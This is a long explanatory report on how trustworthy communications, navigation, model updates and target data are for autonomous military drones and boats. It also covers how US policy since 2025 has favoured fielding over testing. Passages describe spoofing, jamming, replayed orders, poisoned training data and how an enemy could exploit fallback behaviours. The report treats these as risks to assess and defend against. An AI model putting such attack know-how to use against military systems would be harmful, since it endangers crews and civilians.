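# Trusted communications and data for autonomous military systems, and why fielding can outrun their assurance

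## What an autonomous military system needs from its communications and data

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out some tasks, such as navigating or recognising a target, without step-by-step human control. Examples include drones, uncrewed boats, ground vehicles and some missiles. All of them depend on an information infrastructure, meaning the links, networks, cryptographic keys, software and data stores they use to receive and send information. An enemy has good reason to attack that infrastructure rather than the machine, because a boat with a false position or a doctored target list keeps moving and becomes a danger to its owner. Assurance is evidence, strong enough for a stated use, that a system will behave as required. For an autonomous system, much of that evidence has to be about its inputs.

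### Degrees of autonomy

A machine can be autonomous in some functions but not others. For example, a drone may hold its altitude and fly to a waypoint unaided while a pilot does everything else. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, call it a misconception to infer that a whole system is autonomous because particular functions are.

For weapons, the usual starting point is the U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets,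 that an operator has selected. A remotely operated platform is one that somebody elsewhere actively controls. The directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to an unarmed drone that plots its own route, although that drone is an autonomous system in the general sense. The wording may change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, in a June 5, 2026 memorandum meant to speed up military use of AI.

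Existing weapons fall all along this range, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes several. Operators flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that dives on its target and explodes, for nearly the whole flight. Its onboard guidance took over for the final dive and could keep following the chosen target if the data link dropped. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the target groups on their screens, but each drone could correct its own path after losing the radio signal. Anduril's Altius drones can run an entire mission, but by its chief executive's account in 2023, an operator still made the final decision to attack. The owner could move the Altius into a different category by changing the rules for its use, without changing the hardware. At the far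 end is the V2U, a Russian drone that reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator. Israel's Harpy, also at that end, was seeking out and destroying enemy radars in the early 1990s.

Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the vast majority of uncrewed systems in the Russia-Ukraine war are far from autonomous, and that most small drones flown by video are only as effective as their pilots.

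A hypothetical patrol of twenty uncrewed boats and six drones watches a strait. One control station on shore gives the patrol an area to search and a list of vessels to look for. The group divides up the water, plans its own routes and sends a drone to inspect anything unusual. A commercial satellite service connects the patrol to the station, and a radio mesh, in which each craft relays messages for its neighbours, connects the craft to one another. Each craft carries a recognition model, which is software trained on labelled images to distinguish kinds of vessel. Engineers replace that model every month. When the patrol finds a listed vessel, it follows it and reports to the station, where a person decides what to do.

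### The information flows

This patrol needs six kinds of information. The station sends commands to search an area, follow a ship or come home. The craft send back video and telemetry, which is data about their own condition, such as speed, fuel and faults. Each craft also needs its position and the time, usually from navigation satellites such as GPS. Two boats can combine their sightings of one ship only if their clocks agree, and many military radios need a common clock to communicate.

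The remaining flows are slower. Updates to the recognition model arrive monthly, and other software updates arrive at irregular intervals. Training data, the labelled images from which the model learned, never goes aboard, but it shapes how the model behaves there. Target data describes what the patrol is looking for and where it was last seen. Most target data goes aboard before departure, and corrections follow by radio.

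### Four properties that can fail

Each flow has four properties that an enemy or an accident can compromise. Secrecy means that only the intended recipients can read the information. Integrity means that it comes from its claimed source and that nobody has altered it. Availability means that it arrives when the system needs it, and freshness means that it still describes the present. The US National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) set nearly the same standard, calling for information that is timely, accurate, and safe from disruption, corruption or exploitation by the enemy.

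The committee's term "accurate" covers more than integrity. A boat with a salt-crusted camera can send a report that is genuine and unaltered but badly wrong, and no check on the message itself will catch the error.

For the hypothetical patrol, typical failures would look like this:

| Flow | Secrecy fails | Integrity fails | Availability fails | Freshness fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | The enemy learns the search area | A forged order sends the boats home | A real recall never arrives | The enemy records an order and replays it a day later |
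| Video and telemetry | The enemy learns what the patrol has missed | Altered images hide a ship from the operator | The operator loses sight of the boats | The operator steers by a picture that is a minute old |
| Position and time | Position reports give away each boat | A false satellite signal shifts a boat's position by a kilometre | A boat must estimate its position from speed and heading | The last good fix ages while the current carries the boat |
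| Software and model updates | The enemy studies a stolen copy for weaknesses | A tampered model overlooks one type of hull | Only twelve of the twenty boats get the update | Boats run last month's model against a repainted fleet |
| Training data | The enemy learns which vessels the examples leave out | Planted images teach the model a wrong label | Engineers have no pictures of a new enemy craft | The pictures show last year's fleet |
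| Target data | The enemy learns which ships to move | A false entry puts a fishing boat on the list | The list never reaches the drones | The ship left the listed position six hours ago |

Each property can fail separately, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Encryption hides an order from the enemy, but the enemy can record the encrypted order and retransmit it unaltered, and only a check on its age will expose the copy. Remedies can also work against each other. The National Research Council pointed out that one transmission cannot be both powerful enough to overcome jamming and faint enough to escape interception. According to Steckler, units in Ukraine have made a similar trade-off by lowering the resolution of the images passing between drone and pilot to avoid detection.

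### Contested conditions and DDIL

Conditions are contested when an enemy is jamming, deceiving, hacking or destroying parts of the infrastructure while the system operates. A related military acronym, DDIL, stands for denied, degraded, intermittent or limited communications. A denied link carries nothing, a degraded one is slow or full of errors, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a limited one has too little capacity for the traffic. Chappell's *Keeping Defense Operations Connected* uses "low-bandwidth" for the L instead.

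The two terms overlap, but either condition can occur without the other. Distance, weather or overload can produce DDIL with no enemy nearby. An enemy can also contest a patrol whose links are all working by spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Spoofing works best when reception is good, so a test that only switches links off does not cover deception.

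Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that most future operations will take place where connectivity is poor or absent, citing jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons. Ukraine offers solid evidence for this assumption. Steckler reports that electronic warfare there can block GPS and cut the link between drone and pilot, and a growing number of drones now trail a fibre-optic cable back to the operator so that they need no radio link.

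Autonomy is the other way to reduce exposure to jamming, because a drone that navigates without GPS and makes its decisions on board offers a jammer much less to attack. The drone still needs as much information, but must have it earlier. When the satellite service fails, the boats in the hypothetical patrol act on the recognition model, target list and standing orders that their operators loaded at the pier, and the station can no longer correct an error in any of them.

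*AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. It flew with no link to any human, steering by a commercially available Nvidia chip, failed to clear a building, and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues for a treaty and makes the legal point that once jamming cuts a drone off, only what people put into it before launch can count towards their liability. For engineers, the same cut-off means that any checks on such a drone's instructions and software have to happen before launch.

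### Assurance and demonstration

Assurance has to support a claim that a system will work on future occasions, some of which an enemy will choose, whereas a successful demonstration shows only that it worked once, under conditions that somebody chose.

Suppose the hypothetical patrol completes twenty trial missions without a fault. That result cannot comfortably rule out a failure rate of one in seven, because a system with a 14 percent chance of failure per mission would still complete twenty clean missions about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Even this weak conclusion holds only if the trials resemble the real missions. Trials in which nobody jammed the radios or forged a position signal provide no evidence about how the system would handle jamming or forgery.

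Conditions on board can differ from those in the laboratory even without an enemy. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that can run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. A demonstration on a large computer on shore would overstate the performance of the model that goes to sea.

US policy recognises the difference on paper. A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that weapons will function as expected in realistic environments against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Its definition of failure includes degraded communications, jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber attacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain, so a system that stops working when jammed has failed under the directive. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable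 level, not eliminating them, while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon that never fires does not meet the standard. The evidence required therefore depends on the use, and a model good enough to point out a ship to an operator may be far from good enough to choose a target.

Evidence also goes out of date. The directive requires monitoring after fielding, the point at which a weapon becomes available for operational use, to catch changes in the environment, data inputs or manner of use that could lead to failure. The patrol's engineers replace its model every month. Because the earlier trials partly tested the old model, somebody has to decide each time how much of the old evidence still applies. That decision is separate from the authorization to operate, an official's signed acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a military network.

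### The same problem in 2000

Navies faced most of these needs before modern machine learning. The National Research Council wrote *Network-Centric Naval Forces* after the US Navy's chief asked for help with "network-centric warfare". Each of the committee's briefers defined the term differently. The committee took it to mean operations that use networks to join widely dispersed human decision makers, sensors, forces and weapons into one adaptive system.

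It then examined how such a system could fail and found that tactical radio networks were open to spoofing, jamming, interception and the capture of terminals. Proper cryptography at both ends of a link would stop spoofing except from a captured terminal, a problem for which the committee had no good solution. An enemy who overran a single vehicle could add fictitious units to the picture that every commander shared for some time before anyone noticed. Intrusion detection was also poor. Over two weeks, detectors at 100 Air Force bases flagged 2 million sessions, which analysts narrowed by hand to 12,000 suspicious events and then to four real incidents.

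Some of the worst findings concerned planning and readiness ratings and had little to do with technology. The Department of the Navy had "no coherent plans for information network security in its tactical networks". Readiness ratings did not include security, so a force could be rated ready while unable to defend the information its mission depended on. The committee expected no technical solution in the foreseeable future, but it judged that the benefits of networked operations outweighed the risks and recommended going ahead.

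It added the condition that the fleet and the Marines should train with impaired information and prepare fallbacks for network failure. That advice assumed a crew. An officer who sees a ship on the screen but none on the horizon can distrust the screen and improvise. On an uncrewed boat, designers have to build in both the checks on its data and the fallbacks before it sails.

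## Why fielding can move faster than assurance

Delivering a system and gathering evidence about it are separate jobs that can move at different speeds. For the hypothetical patrol, one office buys the boats and sends them to the fleet, while other people test the radios, review each monthly model and sign the security approval. If the boats are ready before the reviews are finished, somebody has to either hold the boats back or send them out on incomplete evidence. Since 2025, American policy has strongly encouraged sending them.

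### Deadlines and rewards attach to delivery

A delivery date is easy to set and check, since anyone can see whether the boats reached the fleet by June. It is harder to judge whether the evidence about those boats is sufficient. If a manager spends four months finding and fixing a flaw, most progress charts will show the programme as four months late.

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, wrote this preference into its AI strategy, a six-page memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

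In the memo, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI, to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users "within 30 days of public release". He also made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The rule is aimed at the large general-purpose models that companies sell to everyone, rather than the small recognition model on a boat. Because the 30 days start at public release, they must cover installation, security approval and any testing, unless the vendor hands the model over early.

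Seven "pace-setting projects", one of them a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, had six months to produce a first demonstration. Their leaders report monthly on how quickly the projects deploy, and the CDAO ranks a wider group of AI projects "by speed and impact". Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. The unclassified text includes no comparable measure of how much a system has been tested or how many of its known flaws remain unresolved.

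Hegseth called on the department to "eliminate blockers to data sharing", authorizations to operate, test and evaluation and certification, contracting, hiring, and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This could mean removing whatever holds up approvals and tests, or removing the approvals and tests themselves. The words "other policies that inhibit" favour the second reading, but Hegseth's speech at SpaceX the same month was closer to the first. According to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers to these activities as "operational risks".

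On either reading, the memo set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The board can therefore waive tests that the Pentagon imposed on itself, but not those that Congress wrote into law. Hegseth did not list the rules he meant or say what should replace a waived check. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University's law school told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing and assurance frameworks.

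*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that, despite pressure to deliver, the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations and had made no statement about the projects' status by mid-August. The paper also finds that President Trump's June 5 memorandum, NSPM-11, gave agencies about a month to deploy new models. Although assurance is one of the memorandum's four pillars, the president named no office to provide it and directed no money to it.

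### Checking capacity is shrinking

In operational testing, typical users rather than the developer test a system under realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee this testing independently of the armed services. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff.

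The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the authorised civilian posts before and after:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
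| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

GAO's work also gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of those were filled at the time. The table may omit some directorates that the reorganisation abolished. Both counts fall to 30 in June 2025, and the office was back up to 45 posts by January 2026.

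The list of weapon programmes that DOT&E oversees also shrank, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. (Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's table shows it is the number after them.) Some of the drop is harmless. Military Times reports that the reasons included finished testing, cancellations and mergers, as well as decisions by the office that it no longer needed to watch a programme.

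Even with the shorter list, each post had more programmes to cover. There were about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts (265/126), nearly six at the low point (173/30) and just under four with the staff of January 2026 (173/45). The ratio is crude because some posts are administrative and the count leaves out military staff, but it fits the accounts of the office's action officers, who assess individual programmes. They told GAO that they had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

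The most serious loss for evaluating radio links and position signals was expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming, spoofing and defending against both. Breaking Defense and Military Times both report that GAO found gaps in this expertise. An evaluator without it can confirm that a developer ran a jamming test, but will struggle to judge whether the test jammer resembled the enemy's.

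Fast-track programmes get still less scrutiny. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" is a route for prototyping and fielding that should take no more than five years. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on this route. Action officers told GAO they feared the services could use it to avoid certain tests. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee such programmes. This matters because the Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by law.

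Much of this evidence is testimony from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and Hegseth's order projected savings of $300 million a year. Military Times points out that GAO described a risk, not a confirmed case of troops receiving a system with an undetected problem. This is only mildly reassuring, since the office lost people whose job was to find such problems.

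The Pentagon's internal AI oversight is also thin. Its Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, but had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The division belongs to the CDAO, which has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025. The under secretary also set up the Barrier Removal Board, so the same official is now responsible for both the checks on AI and the waivers.

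Meanwhile, demand is rising. On May 1, 2026, the department went from one to eight authorised suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry report no matching growth in evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity.

### Backlogs and superseded evidence

Two invented examples show how reviewers fall behind. They need different remedies.

Suppose a military command runs 40 applications and each gets one update a month. The review office can check 25 updates a month, so the queue grows by 15 each month and reaches 90 after six months. Clearing it would then take more than three and a half months, even if no new updates arrived. The command can let the updates wait, which leaves known flaws unrepaired, or install them unreviewed.

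If software took over 80 percent of the reviews, it would handle 32 of the 40 monthly updates and leave 8 for staff who can review 25, so no backlog would form. If the 90 updates were already waiting, staff could use their 17 spare reviews a month to clear them within six months, even if every one needed a person. Automating 37.5 percent of reviews would be enough to stop the queue growing, because it would leave exactly 25 for the staff.

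Automated review can miss serious flaws. Suppose one update in twenty has a serious flaw, human reviewers catch every flaw and the software misses one in five. Over six months the software assesses 192 updates. About ten have a serious flaw, and about two of those reach the field. Installing the 90 queued updates unreviewed under a waiver would let through four or five. On these numbers, automation lets through fewer flawed updates than a waiver unless the software misses nearly half the flaws or more. Software is good at detecting an unsigned file or a known weakness in a library, but it is less likely to detect that a new feature gives a boat an extra way to receive commands.

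In the second example, which concerns time instead of volume, an evaluation takes 45 days and a new model arrives every 30. Evaluators start on version 1 the day it comes out. Version 2 replaces it on day 30, so the report on version 1 appears 15 days after that model left service. If a single team does all the work, it then starts on version 2 and finishes on day 90, 30 days after version 3 replaced it. Version 4 is out by then, and the team moves on to it without ever testing version 3.

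A second team would ensure that somebody evaluates every version, but every report would still arrive 15 days too late. The remedy has to change one of the two intervals. A 20-day evaluation would give the operators current evidence for the last ten days of each model's service. Holding each release until its evaluation ends would cover the whole period of service, but each model would be 45 days old on arrival, which would break a 30-day rule. The evaluators could also test only what changed and reuse the old evidence for the rest. That is risky with a retrained model, because training on new pictures of one hull can alter how the model classifies others.

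### Infrastructure that belongs to no single programme

The hypothetical patrol uses a commercial satellite service, a radio that other units also carry, keys from a central supplier and a target list that an intelligence office maintains. The office that buys the boats owns none of these. It can show that the boats work when the signal is good and the list is correct, and the organizations behind the other parts can show something similar about theirs. Nobody is responsible for finding out what happens when a stolen radio puts a false entry on the list and twenty boats act on it.

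Funding can widen the gap between fielding and assurance, because a repair that benefits several programmes may not be worth its cost to any one of them. Suppose five programmes share a radio network, and repairing the way it distributes keys costs $10 million. The repair would spare each programme an expected loss of $4 million, or $20 million in all. No single manager will pay $10 million to save their own programme $4 million, and each has a deadline to meet.

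Replicator, a Pentagon initiative begun in 2023 to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, had this kind of divided ownership. Steckler reports that it had no budget line and had to use the services' money and contracts. For its main purchase, the Switchblade, one office managed the aircraft and another the munition. By August 2025, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of systems. The Pentagon has since put whole portfolios under single executives, which should help inside each portfolio, but Steckler objects that this does not settle whether systems bought by the Army, Navy and Air Force can fight together. NGC2, the US Army's new battlefield data and software network, raises the same difficulty and is discussed under approvals below.

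DOT&E relied on a non-profit contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, to manage its central store of test data. GAO found that when Hegseth's reorganisation stopped work on the support contract, access to the data was disrupted for about two months. GAO has since asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

Sharing approvals can save work but also spread mistakes. The Department of War memo calls for rapid "reciprocity", under which one official accepts an authorization to operate that another has already signed. Other offices can then skip the same review, but if the first reviewer missed a flaw, they all approve a system that has it.

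### Flaws that stay hidden until an enemy uses them

Most security flaws have no effect on a demonstration, so a manager who leaves them in faces no consequences at the time. Buyers can see that a boat is too slow, but they won't see that it accepts forged commands unless somebody sends one. By the time an enemy finds such a flaw, the manager may well have moved to another post.

Steckler writes that limits in the Switchblade drone's initial testing left it unprepared for the electronic warfare in Ukraine, where it underperformed. Operators can at least notice jamming, because the drone misses or the screen goes blank. But a system keeps working normally after someone copies a key or plants bad examples in its training set, and the attacker has good reason to wait for an important day to exploit it.

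Publishing test results is one way to expose flaws before then, but the public record has also shrunk. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) released a letter in which members of both armed services committees complained that, as of July 31, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website. The letter is partisan in tone, but its complaint is specific and easy to check. It also quotes GAO's warning about weapons that reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". If nobody records that a radio fails under jamming, the unit using it won't know to carry a spare or plan around the failure.

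### The case for fielding early

Delays in fielding also lead to deaths. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American units urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs. Steckler writes that delays of several years led to the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines. No test report lists those deaths as a failure, so an official who is cautious about approving equipment may never see the harm caused by waiting.

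The ordinary process is also slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and GAO expects that to rise. A radio designed at the start of such a programme would face jammers 12 years newer. Critics of the present policy accept much of this. Kane and Chaudhry call the barriers the Pentagon removed "long overdue for removal".

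Deterrence is another reason to field systems quickly. A government deciding whether to attack this year will count the drones its opponent has now and ignore those still on a test range. If war comes anyway, the side that adopted the technology late may have no time to catch up. Steckler, who wants to keep most testing, also warns of this.

Supporters of speed also argue that new equipment should be compared with what troops would otherwise carry. In Ukraine, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures that Steckler cites. A module with those results could fail outright one time in ten and still be far better than no module. Hegseth made the general point in a November 2025 speech that Military Times quotes: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to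 decrease operational risk."

Finally, field use reveals flaws that tests miss. Engineers on a range have to guess what the enemy will do, and they may learn little about this year's jammers from one they built last year. The Switchblade's makers learned more about jamming from Ukraine than from their early trials. The Department of War memo relies on this argument when it calls for continuous field experiments, with feedback "within days not years". Under this approach, testing continues, but much of it happens after delivery.

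A simple inequality shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that going without a system costs *s* lives a month and that testing delays it by *T* months. Let *p* be the chance that it has a serious flaw, *q* the chance that testing finds the flaw, and *L* the lives the flaw would cost in use. Waiting for the test saves lives on balance when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *s* × *T*.

If a system has a 20 percent chance of a flaw that would kill 100 people, and a test would catch that flaw half the time, testing saves ten lives on average. If troops lose two lives a month without the system, the test is worth doing if it takes three months, during which six people die, but not if it takes twelve, during which 24 die. Neither side can measure these quantities well, and the calculation leaves out deterrence, but faster fielding is clearly right for some systems.

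The argument for fielding early and learning from use is weakest for the information infrastructure. When a cheap drone fails, the loss *L* is small because its operator sees the crash and switches to another model. A flaw in a shared network can disable every connected unit at once. Learning from use also depends on seeing the failure, and an enemy who is reading the orders or altering the target list will try to hide it.

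### Better tests instead of fewer

Some critics deny that the military has to choose between speed and oversight. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a George Washington University law article, contends that the AI strategy treats the two as a zero-sum trade-off and so turns governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". Its strongest argument is that the Pentagon is losing the experienced officials needed to decide which rules are safe to waive, through retirements, buyouts and layoffs, while giving those who remain more to decide. The article therefore treats the gap between the power to waive rules and the capacity for oversight as a risk to the integrity of procurement rather than a policy choice.

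The article is right that cutting reviewers doesn't speed up a review. The queue in the first invented example grows when there are fewer reviewers. But some of the trade-off is real. If an evaluation takes 45 days and the deadline is 30, even the best officials must either shorten the evaluation or miss the deadline.

Steckler's more practical answer is to modernise testing and match it to the system. For a cheap drone with a narrow job, trials by the soldiers who will use it may be enough, but a platform that carries out complex operations needs much closer scrutiny. He wants the Pentagon to hire people to attack its own autonomous systems as an enemy would, by poisoning training data and fooling sensors. He also wants it to expand both simulated and live testing. In the inequality, better methods raise *q* and shorten *T*, so testing becomes worthwhile for more systems.

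He also argues that untested equipment may go unused. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The update would still have appeared as delivered on a fielding chart. Rushing equipment into production or service has also led to unreliable equipment in the past. The B-29 bomber went into production before its testing was complete, and the United States lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire. In Vietnam, the rush to field the M-16 left marines with a rifle that was highly prone to failure.

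GAO's audits suggest that skipping early steps often fails to save time. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes entered the middle-tier route with immature technology between 2018 and 2025, and that some programmes left it with nothing they could field. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation that such programmes should begin with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. An earlier GAO review, from December 2025, found that the testing policies for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect practices such as bringing testers in early and testing repeatedly as the design changes. These findings support reforming the old process rather than keeping it, and the reform needs testers.

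### Ukraine and other countries

Ukraine fields systems faster than the United States and has moved much of its checking to the front line. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. Steckler reports that it now takes as little as two weeks. One soldier told him that when a new product fails, "we simply stop using it."

That works because most of the products are cheap, plentiful and under a pilot's control, so soldiers can quickly spot a bad one and abandon it at little cost. Ukraine has been more careful about giving control to autonomous systems. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the autonomous systems available. Its soldiers' method would also do little to expose a flaw that leaves the drone flying normally, such as a video link that the enemy can watch. Ukraine therefore also fields systems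 before the evidence for them is in place, but it can correct visible failures much faster, and the threat to its survival makes the risk easier to justify.

The American audits do not show whether fielding outruns assurance in Britain, the other NATO states or China. Some of the causes should apply anywhere, because any military can share a network among several programmes and any security flaw can stay hidden. But checking capacity depends on national staffing and rules, so finding out whether it lags behind delivery would require each country's own figures for updates, reviewers and waiting times. Steckler reports that China is investing in ways to spread new technology through its forces, and is training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. This bears on how fast China might field AI and what it might do to an opponent's systems, but not on how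 well it checks its own. For allies, national figures would also be incomplete, because a British ship that acts on an American target feed depends on American checks, however thorough Britain's own may be.

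## Deciding what the system does when a link or input is lost

The designers of an autonomous system have to decide, before deployment, what it will do when a link or an input fails. Choosing this behaviour, called a fallback, is the first design task because it determines how strong every later protection must be. If the boats in the hypothetical patrol can search safely for six hours without hearing from the station, a backup radio that takes an hour to get a message through is good enough. If they could search safely for only thirty seconds, they would need a second link that was already running. However, the boats that can search for six hours need better protection for their orders and target lists, because nobody can correct a mistake in them during that time.

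Designers first list every input. For each one, they state how long the system can safely do without it (the tolerable outage), choose a fallback for when that time runs out, and decide who may authorise the fallback in advance.

### The dependency list

An invented list for the hypothetical patrol, which carries no weapons, might look like this:

| Input | Tolerable outage | What sets the limit | Fallback | Who authorises it |
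|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, while searching | 6 hours | Standing orders go stale as traffic and politics change | Go to a preset meeting point | Patrol commander |
| Commands, while following a ship | 40 minutes | The ship could enter another country's waters | Break off and go back to searching | Patrol commander |
| Video and telemetry | 1 hour | Some faults need a person's decision | Record on board; send any faulty boat home | Station watch officer |
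| Position | 1 hour | The boat drifts towards a shipping lane | Move away from the lane, steering by radar and landmarks | Patrol commander |
| Time | 80 minutes | The mesh radios fall out of step | Take the time from one chosen boat | Communications officer |
| Recognition model updates | 60 days | Enemy ships change their appearance | Keep the old model and mark its reports as less certain | Officer responsible for the model |
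| Other software updates | 7 days for a security repair | An enemy can exploit the known flaw | Keep unrepaired boats in port | Fleet commander |
| Training data | 3 months | The next model will not know new craft | Keep the last tested model and send pictures of unfamiliar ships to a person | Officer responsible for the model |
| Target data: list of ships | 24 hours | Analysts revise the list daily | Report listed ships but do not follow them | Intelligence officer |
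| Target data: last known position | 1 hour | The ship has moved | Search the whole area | Patrol commander |

Several of these limits come from dividing the error the patrol can accept by the speed at which the error grows. Suppose a boat without satellite positioning is two nautical miles from a busy shipping lane, drifting toward it on a one-knot current it cannot measure. It would reach the lane in two hours, and the designers allow one hour. A ship doing 15 knots, ten nautical miles from foreign waters, will enter them in 40 minutes. A target's last known position becomes outdated even faster, because the area to search grows with the square of the time. After one hour the 15-knot ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles, and after two hours in one of about 2,800.

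Without a shared time source, the boats' radios can stay connected for only a limited time. If each boat's clock can gain or lose 0.1 microseconds every second, two clocks can drift apart by 0.2 microseconds every second. At that rate, radios that tolerate a difference of one millisecond would lose contact after 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. The boats get both position and time from the same satellites, so a jammer that blocks GPS would first leave them unsure where they are and then, some twenty minutes later, break the radio mesh, even without jamming the radios. Taking the time from one boat prevents this, because a clock error that every boat shares does not affect the mesh. Designers should check the whole list for single causes like this that can disrupt several links or inputs. Loss of the patrol's commercial satellite service is another, since that service carries commands,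 video, telemetry and target corrections.

The list also needs a definition of "lost". Commonly, the station sends a short signal, or heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the boat treats the link as lost after missing several in a row. Suppose the station sends one a minute and one in ten fails to arrive by chance. A boat that reacts to three misses in a row would have about 1.3 false alarms a day, or 26 a day across twenty boats. Waiting for five misses reduces that to about one every four days across all twenty, and delays the response to a real loss by only two minutes. Real losses tend to cluster, so false alarms would be more frequent than these figures suggest. The boat also needs a rule for returning to normal, or an intermittent link will keep switching it between two behaviours. Counting missed signals won't detect a false position signal, which keeps arriving on schedule, so the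 boat needs the separate checks described below.

### What an enemy gains from each fallback

An enemy with a jammer can choose when and where to trigger a fallback, and after watching it a few times they will know what the system does next. An ordinary satellite outage, like the one the US Navy suffered (described in the next section), triggers the same behaviour, but nobody chooses when or where it happens.

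Stopping is the simplest fallback, and the right one in a harbour, where an unsupervised boat could hit someone. At sea, stopping lets the enemy choose where each boat sits still and then tow it away, along with its keys, recognition model and target list. Some machines can't stop at all, such as fixed-wing drones, which have to keep moving to stay in the air.

Returning home protects the boats but abandons the mission. An enemy who wants the strait unobserved for a few hours only has to jam the patrol long enough to make it leave. If all twenty boats take the shortest route back, they also reveal their base and follow a predictable path where they can be ambushed. Because the boats must navigate to get home, this fallback may fail if the enemy jams GPS as well as the satellite link.

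Loitering, or circling in one place, suits short interruptions because the boats can resume work as soon as the link comes back. It uses fuel, so a boat with ten hours of fuel that needs six to get home can wait for at most four. An enemy who keeps jamming for those four hours forces the boat to leave and has that long to attack it in a known place. A loiter therefore needs a time limit and another fallback to follow it.

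A system that continues to a preset point keeps working and may get past the jamming. This is often the best choice for unarmed patrol boats. But the boats keep following old orders, so an enemy can use jamming to stop the station from steering them round a minefield or calling them off because of a ceasefire. A captured boat would also reveal the meeting point, so the patrol should have several and change them for each trip.

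Only armed drones have the option of finishing an engagement that a person has already approved. If they do this after losing the link, jamming no longer protects the target, so the enemy has less reason to jam. But jamming still stops the operator from calling off the attack, which an enemy may want, for instance after bringing a civilian ferry alongside the target. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in a host country after an incident that harmed the country's civilians. In his view, this makes adversaries more likely to manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such an incident.

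"Already approved" is also hard to define. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, because the approval covered a formation that no longer exists, and a lone tank nearby may never have belonged to it.

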